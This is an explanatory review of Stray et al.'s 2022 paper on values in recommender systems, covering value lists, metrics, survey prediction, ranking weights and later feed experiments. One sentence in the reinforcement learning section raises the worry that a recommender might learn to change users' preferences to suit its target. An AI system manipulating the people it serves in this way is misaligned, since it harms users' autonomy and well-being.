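# Building Human Values into Recommender Systems: Stray et al.'s 2022 Synthesis

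## What is the paper, and which values does it list?

A recommender system is an algorithm that selects and orders items for a person, usually without a search query. Recommenders choose the posts in a social media feed, the next video on YouTube, the songs that play after a playlist ends and the products on a shop's front page. Modern recommenders descend from the collaborative filtering systems of the 1990s, which found patterns across users ("people who liked this also liked that"). Search meets only part of the same need because people can't search for a news event they haven't heard of.

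In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), Jonathan Stray of UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and 20 co-authors ask what companies should tune recommender algorithms for, if not clicks and watch time. They list values, explain how companies could measure them and build them into a product, and identify open problems.

### How a recommender works

Every recommender starts with a pool of items. A newspaper produces its own, a music service takes them from publishers, and a social network accepts whatever its users post. Stray and colleagues describe a simplified design with four stages between that pool and the screen. Many products share its outline, though none matches it exactly.

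In the first stage, moderation, people and software remove items that break the platform's rules. The other stages run when a user opens the app. Candidate generation cuts a collection that can hold billions of items down to a few hundred or a few thousand, using fast filters that deliberately let in too much. Ranking then scores each candidate using dozens or hundreds of signals about the item, the user and the moment (such as the time of day or the video now playing). Re-ranking compares the remaining items with one another, which ranking usually doesn't do, so it can catch problems with the feed as a whole, such as ten posts in a row on the same topic.

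The ranking score usually depends on a prediction of how likely the user is to click, share, reply or keep watching. Engineers call this optimizing for engagement. Stray and colleagues define engagement as a set of behaviours that users produce in normal use of a platform and that someone believes correlate with value for the user, the platform or another stakeholder (their term for anyone a recommender affects, including creators and non-users). Survey answers don't count, because filling in surveys isn't normal use. Engagement in this sense doesn't have to benefit the user, since a click can earn the platform money and leave the reader annoyed.

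Clickbait is the clearest case of people's behaviour differing from what they value, and WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* uses it as its example. Stray and colleagues add less obvious cases. People act on biases and poor information, some are addicted or under pressure from others, and some have had bad options for so long that they no longer expect better. Some outcomes may also leave no usable trace on the platform. For example, clicks are unlikely to show whether a user's life has improved over the past year.

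Engagement still has some value as a signal. According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, high engagement sometimes means that the system showed somebody something important or started a worthwhile debate, and engagement dominates recommendations even at public-interest organizations such as the BBC. However, *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), notes that engagement signals, and even surveys and well-being measures, mostly capture what individuals want for themselves. A society may also care about things that no single user is asking for.

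### The authors, and why they write about values

The preprint dates from July 2022. The journal *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems* published a revised version online on 13 November 2023 and in print in its June 2024 issue. The revision added a 22nd author, Chloe Bakalar of Meta. Four of the 22 give Meta as their employer, two Spotify, two the BBC and one Google. Most of the others work at universities or in civil society. One author, Spandana Singh, moved from the think tank New America to Meta between the two versions.

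This mix helps because companies publish little about how they engineer values into large recommenders, and Stray and colleagues rely on what they had seen at several platforms. It also shapes the paper's scope, as they ask what the people who run today's big recommenders can do now or soon, and largely take those operators as given.

Stray et al. define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", a working definition from value-sensitive design, a field that studies how to account for values when building technology. The definition is deliberately broad. Debates about AI alignment, fairness, content integrity, well-being and human rights each have their own vocabulary, and Stray et al. treat them all as debates about values without trying to reconcile the vocabularies.

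People asked Stray and colleagues why they didn't write about harms instead, since a feed that contributes to depression seems a more urgent problem than one that fails to make users happy. They replied in a passage of the preprint that they left out of the journal version. They said the difference can be one of wording, because a harm arises when a system acts against somebody's values. But they also think a list of harms is too narrow. Biomedical ethics has long required researchers to do good as well as avoid harm, and to respect autonomy and justice, and they see no reason to hold recommenders to a lower standard.

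The paper's last argument, which seems the most persuasive, is about engineering. A news recommender shouldn't promote falsehoods, but that rule doesn't determine which of the thousands of true stories to put at the top. Prohibitions alone can be enough for moderation, but a ranking system has to score every item that remains, so it also needs some notion of which items are better.

### Making the list

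Stray and colleagues started from four earlier compilations: a survey of AI ethics policy documents, a large BBC research project on users' needs, a collection of well-being metrics from the engineering association IEEE, and an IEEE process for ethical system design. They merged these into a first list of values and took it to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body of roughly 100 academic, civil society, industry and media organizations. About 40 people from those organizations responded to an open invitation and discussed the list in small groups at a workshop.

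Stray et al. cite *If We Want Platforms to Think Beyond Engagement* (Leibowicz, Moon Sehat and colleagues, 2021) for the make-up of the workshop. Of the 29 people who identified themselves in a survey beforehand, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from academia. Almost all were based in the United States.

Stray et al. anticipated this slant and added a set of "techno-moral virtues" intended to be global, the feminist ethic of care, which stresses relationships and responsibilities to particular people, and African philosophical traditions that centre on the bonds between persons. They then pooled the first list, every value that came up in the workshop transcripts, the values in literature that participants had sent in, and the answers to a short survey afterwards. The authors alone merged and edited this pool over several rounds to produce the final list.

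The preprint gives a slightly different history. In it, Stray and colleagues report that about 40 interested people from the Partnership's membership picked a type of recommender, such as social media or news, and rated how much each value mattered for it. The researchers also added a few items on their own judgement to cover known problems such as polarization. The journal version omits the ratings, which is a small loss because they would have been a crude start on setting priorities.

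### The values

Stray et al. say the main difficulty was deciding how specific the listed values should be. They wanted each value to be narrower than "do good" and broader than any particular metric (a number for judging how well a system serves a value). They sort the resulting list into six themes.

| Theme | Values |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | Usefulness; control; agency, autonomy and efficacy |
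| Well-being | Well-being; connection; physical health; mental health; community and belonging; recognition and acknowledgment; self-expression and authenticity; care, compassion and empathy; self-actualization and personal growth; inspiration and awe; entertainment |
| Legal and human rights | Privacy; freedom of expression; liberty; fairness, equality and equity; accessibility and inclusiveness; transparency and explainability; accountability |
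| Public discourse | Accuracy; diversity; knowledge and informativeness; civic engagement; tolerance and constructive discourse |
| Safety | Safety and security |
| Societal values | Progress; labor; tradition and history; environmental sustainability; duty |

The list has 32 entries. In an appendix, Stray and colleagues give an interpretation, an example indicator and an example design for 31 of them, leaving out entertainment. They don't explain the omission, which looks like an oversight. It is an odd one because entertainment streaming is one of the three kinds of service they focus on.

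The list is more uneven than a table suggests. Well-being has eleven entries and safety has one. Privacy, agency, control, transparency, accessibility and accountability matter mainly as means, and Stray et al. say they draw much of their importance from deeper principles such as autonomy and justice. Some entries also cover several concerns. Privacy, for example, includes what a system infers about a user, what it reveals directly to other people, and what somebody could work out about one user from another user's recommendations.

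The societal theme is the weakest part of the list. Stray et al. concede that they found nothing in their workshop or reading to suggest that these values were particularly relevant to online platforms, and they know of no design that would promote progress. Their preprint discussed only five themes, omitting this one. They still include the values because cultures weigh things like duty and tradition differently, and a mostly American workshop is poor evidence that nobody wants them.

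### Well-being

The paper lists well-being both as a theme and as a value within that theme, which reflects disagreement about what the word means. Policymakers often use it broadly, to include health, relationships and much else. For a long time, the usual proxies for well-being were objective, such as employment, low crime and prosperity. More recently, researchers have also asked people how they think their lives are going.

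Well-being questionnaires measure different things. The Satisfaction with Life Scale asks people how far they agree with statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent". The Positive Affect and Negative Affect Scales ask how interested, distressed, excited or upset they felt over the past week. The Scale of Psychological Wellbeing covers purpose in life, self-acceptance and good relationships. A new parent could easily score high on life satisfaction and low on the week's mood. A platform that wants to promote well-being has to decide which of these to promote, and Stray and colleagues report little consensus to guide that choice.

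The evidence they had on social media and well-being points both ways:

- In a study of more than 2,000 college students, social media use went along with higher life satisfaction, civic engagement and social trust.
- A longitudinal study found that self-reported mental health fell by 5% to 8% of a standard deviation with social media use.
- Hunt Allcott and colleagues found in an experiment that people who deactivated their accounts for four weeks spent more time with others offline and reported better subjective well-being.
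- Some researchers think that the kind of use matters more than the hours, with active use helping and passive use harming.

The deactivation experiment deserves more weight than the student study, because unhappy or isolated people may already use social media differently. But the experiment can't isolate the ranking algorithm's effect, because people who deactivate an account also lose their friends' messages, the urge to post, and the comparisons with other people's holidays. Stray and colleagues point out that most of this research wasn't designed to separate the algorithm's effects from those of the rest of social media.

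The same goes for addiction. In another experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who had abstained for a while, or who could set limits on their future screen time, went on to use social media less, which suggests that habit and weak self-control play a part in its use. But researchers have found broadcast television addictive in a similar sense, and it shows everybody the same programmes. The studies therefore give some reason to worry about social media, but much less information about what a better ranking would achieve. One of Stray et al.'s example designs for well-being, a screen-time limit, doesn't change the ranking. They call long-term well-being a major open problem, since nobody has settled how to define it for a given service, measure it in a running product, or optimize for effects that take months or years to show.

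### Agency and control

Stray and colleagues distinguish control from agency, though the two words are close to synonyms in everyday speech. Control is about the recommender itself. Users should be able to choose what kind of content they see and how far the system personalizes it, and to understand what determines the result. Agency is about the rest of the user's life. A recommender that helps somebody learn a trade or find a job supports their agency even if it has no settings. A feed with many settings can still undermine agency if it takes up an evening that the user had set aside for something else.

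Stray et al. suggest different survey items for control and agency. For control, people rate the statement "I feel in control of my news feed". For agency, they rate "It is easy for me to stick to my aims and accomplish my goals". But when Stray et al. discuss design, they give recommender controls as the example for both values. This is a weak example for agency, and the research on controls suggests it may be weak for control too.

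People can feel in control of a feed without having control. *The Illusion of Control*, a 2018 paper by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, showed this with an interview study and an online study of a feed with settings whose effect was hard to check. Viewers were more satisfied when the feed had controls, whether or not the controls worked, and they often blamed themselves when the feed didn't match what they had asked for. People can also have control without feeling it. Felicia Loecherbach and colleagues gave news readers a working control over the diversity of their feed and found no correlation between how diverse the items were and how diverse they seemed to readers.

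A later and larger study by Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, found a smaller placebo effect. In it, 762 US adults browsed a Twitter feed for a minute with no setting, a slider that filtered posts by popularity, a fake slider that only shuffled them, or a button that swapped the first two threads. Offering a setting raised satisfaction by about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with roughly one point in the original work. Follow-up experiments on 123 regular Twitter users found the same small effect. The result makes the 2018 figure look too high, but it doesn't rule out larger effects elsewhere, because participants spent only a minute with a feed that mostly wasn't their own.

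Low use is harder to fix. In an experiment, Hsu and colleagues placed a slider near the top of the screen, and only about 30% of the participants who were given it ever touched it. Stray and colleagues write that on real platforms, no more than a few percent of users ever use most controls. Many people don't know the settings exist, find them hard to use, or see no point in them.

Part of the difficulty is that users' requests can be ambiguous. If a user asks for less football, it is unclear how much less they want, whether the request holds for tonight or for good, and whether it covers a story about players protesting at a match. The authors prefer to collect preferences from things that people already want to do. LinkedIn's "Insightful" reaction, for instance, sends a message to the person who posted and also gives the recommender information about the post. Even so, they expect that most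 users will never change a default, so whoever sets it will make most of the decisions.

Even when a user states a wish clearly, it can be unclear whether the platform should grant it. Stray et al. imagine a user who asks for dieting videos on a platform that can infer they have an eating disorder, where research links such videos to bad outcomes for people with that condition. They ask whether it is reasonable, "or even obligatory", to refuse, and leave the question open. Hsu and colleagues discuss a similar case and lean towards the view that a platform might quietly ignore the request, reasoning that the user would endorse the plan to protect their own health.

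The distinction between agency and control helps a little here. Refusing reduces the user's control over the feed, but whether it reduces their agency depends on what they are trying to do with their life. A platform that acts on a guess about that has made a medical inference the user may never have agreed to, so the case also involves a conflict between mental health and privacy.

### Who chooses?

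Many of the values on the list conflict with each other. Freedom of expression can reduce safety, because letting users post whatever they like may make others feel threatened. Guessing at a user's illnesses may violate their privacy, but an early warning might help them. Users enjoy entertainment right away, while information may not help them until much later. Creators, users, platforms and bystanders also want different things from the same ranking. People can therefore accept all 32 values and still disagree about what a feed should contain.

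Who drew up the list therefore matters. About 40 people attended the workshop, nearly all in the United States and all from organizations connected to the Partnership. Ordinary users were not represented. The authors who edited the result include nine employees of companies and broadcasters that run recommenders.

Stray and colleagues started their list of values from four sources, including the BBC's research with users. The list covers the values that came up in qualitative studies of people who use recommenders. They say it is neither comprehensive nor universal, don't rank the entries, and present it as "one list of broadly important themes".

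That seems a fair defence of the list as a checklist, since an unneeded entry does little damage and anyone can add a missing one. The defence doesn't extend to priorities, where the make-up of the group matters more. *Project HERMES*, from the Slovak research institute KInIT, had several groups of stakeholders rate a framework of 31 values inspired by the paper, and produced a top ten for each group. The groups had much the same list, but their priorities would have led them to build different feeds. Business people favoured organizational goals and efficiency. Outside stakeholders put user well-being, social impact and ethical safeguards first. Developers tended to choose values they could turn into specifications, such as transparency and accuracy.

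Stray and colleagues offer no process for settling such differences, and they list this first among their open problems. They mention participatory design, juries of users and the joint choice of metrics as possible approaches, but consider the last two not yet well developed for recommenders. Their account of how a company builds a value into a product assumes that somebody has already decided which value to favour.

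## How can a value be measured and built into a ranking?

A company that wants to favour a value needs a metric that rises when its product serves that value better. Stray and colleagues call turning a broad idea into something measurable "operationalizing" the value. This takes a lot of judgement. To protect users from hate speech, for example, a platform has to decide what counts as hate speech, and people dispute every definition. Whoever defines the metric makes that choice, even if they see the job as purely technical.

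### What makes a good metric

Researchers usually judge a measurement by its validity (whether it captures the right thing) and its reliability (whether repeated measurements give consistent results). A well-being score based only on mood leaves out purpose and relationships, so it lacks content validity, however well it tracks mood. A new metric should also agree with trusted measures and capture something they miss. To check reliability, researchers repeat the measurement, compare different judges, or ask the same question in different words.

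A metric can do well on these checks overall and still mislead about particular groups. Dwell time, the time somebody spends on an item, is a common proxy for satisfaction. If older users read more slowly than younger ones, dwell time will overstate how satisfied older users are with the feed.

The people affected also have to accept the metric as legitimate, so Stray and colleagues argue that two metrics that track an outcome equally well may not be interchangeable. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms. (A journal version appeared in 2025 as *Ranking by Engagement and Non-Engagement Signals*. Stray is a co-author, so the paper isn't fully independent of the 2022 synthesis.) Cunningham and colleagues note, for example, that a platform can try out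 survey wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. If so, the question had good validity, but the people answering it didn't know what their answers were for.

Values are particularly hard to measure reliably because people disagree about which ones a post expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 people rate 5,211 posts from real X feeds against 19 basic values from cross-cultural psychology. Everyone who rated one post about invisible disabilities thought it expressed concern for others and not tradition, but they split over humility. Agreement was low across the dataset, and an off-the-shelf language model agreed with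 people even less than they agreed with one another.

The researchers then fine-tuned a model and calibrated it to each person using a few of their ratings. Its predictions correlated with the person's judgements 66% more strongly than other people's ratings did, and 28% more strongly than the consensus did. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people, which would remain even if a better model learned to predict them. Personal calibration seems to suit a value like inspiration, which depends on the user's own experience. It suits tolerance less well, because a user who doesn't consider abuse of their opponents intolerant would get a feed that treats it as acceptable.

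### Behaviour, surveys and annotation

Of the three main sources of data for platforms' metrics, behaviour is by far the most plentiful, but its meaning depends on circumstances. Dwell time, for instance, varies with whether an item is the first one a person clicks in a list. A small share of users also produces most of the clicks and comments. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that behavioural data are biased towards fast, emotional reactions. These are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so a model trained on behaviour mostly learns a person's reactive side. The argument is theoretical, but it fits what platforms told Cunningham and colleagues, who heard that bookmarks and long comments are better than quick reactions at predicting whether users will keep coming back.

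Platforms can use surveys to ask users about a value directly. If somebody likes a photo of a singer at an awards show, the platform has to ask to find out whether they care about the singer, the show or the dress. Platforms also show surveys to a random sample, so the answers don't come only from their most active users, although some people still ignore the question. The main weakness is that the answers depend on the wording. Workshop participants had seen large differences between the answers when people were asked whether a post makes them angry and when they were asked whether it would make people angry. Participants also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once dealt with this by offering "not good" and four grades of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding".

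In human annotation, people label items according to a definition. Most annotators are paid raters, but the Swedish public broadcaster has its own editors rate each story for importance, public service value and lifespan. Annotation can cover qualities that readers can't judge well, such as whether a story is accurate. But it is expensive, raters are inconsistent, and looking at disturbing material all day can harm their mental health.

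### Predicting survey answers

Platforms can ask only a tiny fraction of users about a tiny fraction of items. Survey prediction stretches those answers over everything else by training a model to guess how a user would answer a question about an item, then ranking by the guess. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how this works for short videos:

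1. Every day, the system picks random viewing sessions and asks a single question about the video just watched: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. Engineers weight the answers to correct for who saw the survey and who bothered to reply, then reduce each answer to a yes or a no.
3. They train a small model on these answers. Its inputs include the predictions that the main ranking model already makes about the user and the video.
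4. For each candidate video, the small model gives a probability that this user would be satisfied with it.
5. The ranking formula takes in that probability along with everything else. Videos with a high score get a modest boost and those with a low score move down.

The model is much better than the rule of thumb it replaced, with precision rising from 48.3% to 63.2%. But more than a third of the videos it marks as a match are still not a match according to the viewer, and it misses about a third of the videos that viewers would call a match.

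One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. This correlation is weak, accounting for only 4% of the variation in answers, but it can still be useful because a ranker chooses from hundreds of candidates. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the actual answers for the top 10% of posts by prediction will average about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean for all posts.

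Stray and colleagues say survey prediction is common in industry, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop were using item surveys. However, the Knight-Georgetown Institute says using surveys as recommendation signals is "far from pervasive". Both could be right if the practice is concentrated among the largest companies, which have enough users to survey.

A predicted answer is still a proxy, and under Goodhart's law a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target. Stray and colleagues give the example of school tests, which mean less once teachers start teaching to them. In a feed, the prediction can drift from the real answer, because a ranker that picks the highest predictions out of hundreds tends to pick posts that the model has overrated. Creators may also learn what the model rewards. Fresh surveys can catch these problems. In Meta's live test on more than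 10 million users, the share of high ratings that people actually gave rose by 5.4%, so the model's errors hadn't cancelled out the gain.

Survey answers can also drift away from the value they are meant to measure, and collecting more answers to the same question won't reveal that. If people say that each video matches their interests but regret the evening they spent watching, the survey results will still look good. To notice the problem, the company has to measure something else as well, for example by interviewing users.

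### The ranking score

Once there is a prediction for each thing the company cares about, the ranker has to combine them. At its core, the usual formula is a weighted sum:

score = (weight × predicted probability), added up over each user action, + (weight × value), added up over each other signal

User actions include clicks, comments and shares. Other signals can range from a source's credibility to a predicted survey answer.

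An invented example shows what the weights do. A ranker has to order two posts using these predictions:

| | Click | Comment | Says it was "worth your time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Post B | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

Suppose a click has a weight of 1, a comment has a weight of 5, and the survey prediction has no weight. Post A scores 0.30 + 5 × 0.10 = 0.80, and post B scores 0.20 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.40, so A ranks first. If the survey prediction gets a weight of *w*, the scores become 0.80 + 0.30*w* for A and 0.40 + 0.80*w* for B, so B ranks first when *w* is above 0.8.

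None of the predictions changed. The order depends on how much the company values a "worth your time" answer compared with a comment. At a weight of 0.8, one comment counts as much as 6.25 such answers. An experiment can show how many comments the platform would lose by raising the weight, but not whether the loss is justified.

Setting the comment weight is also a judgement. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. If the comment weight in the example drops to zero, B needs a survey weight of only 0.2 to overtake A.

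A company that chooses whichever weights keep the most users over the long term is still making a value judgement, and Cunningham and colleagues report that those weights are very hard to find. Each experiment has to be large and long, so a platform can try only a few combinations. Data from ordinary use are more plentiful, but users who comment a lot differ from other users in ways that are hard to correct for.

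### News diversity in seven steps

Changing a product takes more than a formula. Stray and colleagues set out seven steps, using the example of a news service that wants readers to understand more than one political perspective and plans to show them more diverse articles. The plan is based on two assumptions, that readers currently see too little diversity and that seeing more would make them more tolerant. The evidence on both is mixed.

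1. **Research unintended consequences.** The team studies earlier attempts to build tolerance through exposure, including the failures. It tests the idea on its own users and looks for backfire effects, where people reject the other side's articles and harden their views.
2. **Develop a metric.** The team writes a question for human raters, such as whether a set of articles includes "constructive contributions from multiple perspectives". It collects good and bad examples and trains a model to predict the raters' verdict on a new set.
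3. **Consider different designs.** The service could leave the ranking alone and show related articles from other viewpoints under each story. In the example, the team chooses to change the ranking.
4. **Implement the change.** Diversity is a property of a whole list, and scoring lists is slower and more expensive than scoring single items, so the team may need new algorithms.
5. **Evaluate and advocate.** The team tests the change on old data, then on a small group of users. If diversity goes up but engagement or another quality metric goes down, teams inside the company negotiate over whether to accept the loss.
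6. **Set guardrails.** A limit on how far any later change may reduce diversity prevents other teams from undoing the gain by accident.
7. **Monitor outputs and outcomes.** The team checks that the recommended lists stay diverse and keeps collecting ratings to update the model. It also checks whether readers are in fact becoming more tolerant, and whether that is still the right goal.

The process is realistic about how companies work, and it includes a step that is easy to skip. Without it, a team can meet its diversity target for years and never find out whether readers have become more tolerant. The process is weakest at step five, where the negotiators all work for the company, so readers and publishers have no say unless somebody brought them in earlier.

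When the goal is a particular mix of topics, a more recent method can carry out the fourth step without retraining the model. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a trained news recommender and multiplies each article's probability by its category's target share divided by that category's current share. If opinion pieces make up 3% of what the model would recommend and the editor wants 6%, the method doubles the probability of every opinion piece, then rescales all the probabilities to total 100%. A separate setting controls how strongly the correction applies.

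They tested the method on logs from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*, without showing the results to live readers. Steering towards the mix of articles that editors had made available slightly improved the model's predictions of what people would click, while giving every category an equal share generally made them worse. The effect of pursuing a value on click predictions therefore depends partly on how the company defines that value.

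The correction works on the total across all readers, which limits what it can do for diversity. The overall mix could match the target while one reader sees only sport and another only crime. Kruse and colleagues compared each reader's top ten with the editors' mix and found that the correction reduced the standard measure of mismatch only from 3.80 to 3.42 at best, while an older method that rebuilds each list item by item reduced it to 0.50. A balanced mix of topics could also still present a single political viewpoint.

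### Setting the trade-offs

Social choice theory, a field of economics, offers a more principled way to settle conflicts than negotiation between product teams. Each stakeholder has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome according to how much they would like it. A social welfare function combines these numbers into one for society, and the company picks the ranking policy with the highest expected social welfare. A user's utility can also depend on how others are treated, such as whether sellers get fair treatment.

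Stray and colleagues see two obstacles. The first is that nobody knows people's utility functions. Comparing long series of options is demanding for users, and their behaviour is a poor substitute for those comparisons. Some people would also misreport their preferences. Creators, for example, have an incentive to claim that their work suits everybody. The second obstacle is that somebody has to decide which outcomes to compare, whose preferences count, and which rights no majority can override. The choice to add up utilities also matters. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% change across all users might be a 10% change for a tenth of them, and the total would be the same if every user changed by 1%.

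Multi-objective optimization is more limited because it rules out inferior rankings without choosing among those that remain. Engineers estimate how each possible ranking does on several goals and discard a ranking if another does better on at least one goal and no worse on the others. The remaining rankings are Pareto efficient, meaning that doing better on one goal requires doing worse on another. In the invented example, putting A first brings more comments and putting B first brings more satisfied readers, so both orders remain.

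Another approach is to infer the weights from users' explicit feedback. Stray and colleagues describe how Smitha Milli and colleagues did this with Twitter's "see less often" option. Few people click it, but those who do are clearly unhappy with the tweet, so Milli and colleagues treated these clicks as the ground truth for negative value. They then built a causal Bayesian network, a model of which actions depend on which others (for example, a user has to view a tweet before sharing it). They used the links between these rare clicks and more common actions to infer how strongly a like, a share or a view indicates value.

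Some evidence suggests that rare complaints carry this much information. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When it used them to predict dislikes and ranked posts by those predictions, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. But people who use such controls may not be typical, and some report or hide posts to reduce an opponent's reach. Someone also has to decide that "see less often" is the right ground truth. A user might hide a post about a famine because it is upsetting, even though they think it is important.

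### Why long-term value is hard to optimize

Most recommenders predict only how a user will respond to the next set of items, and rank the items by that prediction. Many use a long history of the user's behavior and can even infer a passing state such as boredom, but they use this information only to predict the next response.

Short tests can make a good change look bad. Cunningham and colleagues report that companies usually test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above the comparison group's. Facebook removed some quality signals from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others on most metrics, but after two years they were less active.

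Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose a series of actions for their total reward, could help in principle. A recommender could show a duller feed today if that led to better results over the month. The news service could plan for diversity over several weeks instead of forcing it into every list. In one educational setting, a reinforcement learning recommender helped students learn faster and complete more courses than a fixed sequence of lessons did. Commercial recommenders have mostly used the method to increase long-term engagement. It also raises the worry that a system might learn to change its users' preferences to suit its target.

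Stray and colleagues describe several technical obstacles. The system usually has to learn from records of how people responded to an older recommender, which may not show how they would respond to a new one. It may have to choose among millions of items, and the items in a feed affect one another. A more basic problem is probably that users can take three to six months to adapt fully to a change. By then they have seen thousands of items and the company has probably changed the product again, so it is very hard to tell which recommendations affected them.

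The effects are also small. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By a standard calculation, detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300 survey answers in each of two groups, and an effect of 0.01 takes about 157,000. A large platform can collect that many answers for a single experiment, but a learning system would have to compare many policies and wait several months for each one's results.

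Platforms at the workshop had more success with narrower goals. One said it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but that raising their general well-being was quite difficult. Another suggested asking people about their last session on the app, because those answers respond to ranking changes sooner than broad attitudes do and cover more than a question about a single post. A company that ranks by such answers still has to check that better sessions improve users' lives.

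## Do value-based feeds work in experiments, and what would lead platforms to adopt them?

Ranking by survey answers only makes sense if people want something different from what they click on. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on Twitter shortly before it became X. For each of 806 US users, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

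Overall, users wanted the tweets picked by the engagement ranking very slightly more than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But when the tweets were political, they wanted the ranking's picks less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those political tweets were also much angrier than the newest ones, and the ranking's tweets made users feel worse about the other party.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed made of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement feed, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A feed that follows people's stated wishes can therefore serve individual users without doing much to promote tolerance. When the researchers chose the less hostile of equally wanted tweets,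 hostility fell sharply and users didn't see more of their own side. These simulations had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and nobody used the resulting feeds.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave people alternative feeds for several months in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Jonathan Stray, who led the 2022 synthesis, also led this experiment. His team picked three ranking algorithms through a competition with expert judges and added two of its own.

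Participants installed a browser extension on their computers. When they opened Facebook, Reddit or X, the extension sent the text of the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the feed appeared. The server took the same half second to reply for all participants, including the control group, so a slower feed couldn't explain differences between groups. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through a US presidential election, and the final sample included 9,386 people.

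The main outcome was affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Several of the algorithms promoted bridging content, which is posts that appeal to both sides of a divide or show qualities such as curiosity and compassion. The table gives each algorithm's effect in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks estimates that differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

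| Algorithm | Change to the feed | Polarization | User experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show reasoning, respect, compassion and similar qualities | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and moves down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political posts with ones that defy expectations about a party | −0.020 | −0.064* |
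| Diverse Approval | Replaces political and social posts with ones that a language model expects both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The team building these algorithms ran into measurement problems that any platform would face. They had to drop a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly detected long comments. Diverse Approval relied on a language model's estimates of what an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable, and nobody systematically checked those estimates.

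Across all five algorithms, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The average gap was about 40 points. In the United States it has grown by roughly 0.6 points a year over four decades, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth. Participants became slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own, in about equal measure, so only about half of the change looks much like tolerance.

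Daily active time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The user experience index, which covers experiences such as learning something useful or seeing something "bad for the world", got slightly worse. Stray and colleagues found no measurable change in well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. They also found no measurable change in news knowledge, even with Add News, which they designed to increase it.

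### How strong is the evidence?

The polarization result is statistically fragile. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the plan published before the experiment, listed ten primary outcomes. Even if none of the algorithms had any effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. Stray and colleagues report no correction for multiple tests. Going by the published estimate and its standard error, chance alone would produce a polarization effect this large about 2% of the time, while the strictest common correction would require 0.5%. The worsening of user experience meets that threshold, but the reduction in polarization does not. The 1.5-point change on the 100-point scale, by itself, is significant only at the 10% level.

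There are also reasons to take the result seriously. The team planned in advance to combine the five algorithms, and all five estimates point in the same direction. The result barely changes when the researchers include people who kept the extension for only two days or exclude those who kept it for less than two weeks.

Of the roughly 17,000 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 answered the final survey, while the plan had allowed for up to 12,000. Everyone saw their normal feed for at least the first two weeks, so the algorithms can't have driven away the thousands who left in the first week. After that, people in the treatment and control groups answered surveys at about the same rate. Dropout therefore probably didn't create the effect, though the people who stayed may differ from ordinary users.

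Most participants (62%) identified as Democrats or leaned that way, but the estimated effect was about the same for Democrats (0.026) as for everyone else (0.032). The choice of platforms may matter more, because among people who hadn't used X in the two weeks before the changes began, the estimated effect was only 0.015 and could easily be zero. The evidence that these algorithms reduce polarization on Facebook and Reddit alone is therefore weak.

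Google's Jigsaw unit partly funded the two bridging algorithms and supplied their classifiers, and two of its employees are among the authors. One of those algorithms produced a significant reduction, and Add News produced the other without Jigsaw's classifiers, so the case for value-based ranking doesn't depend entirely on a funder's product.

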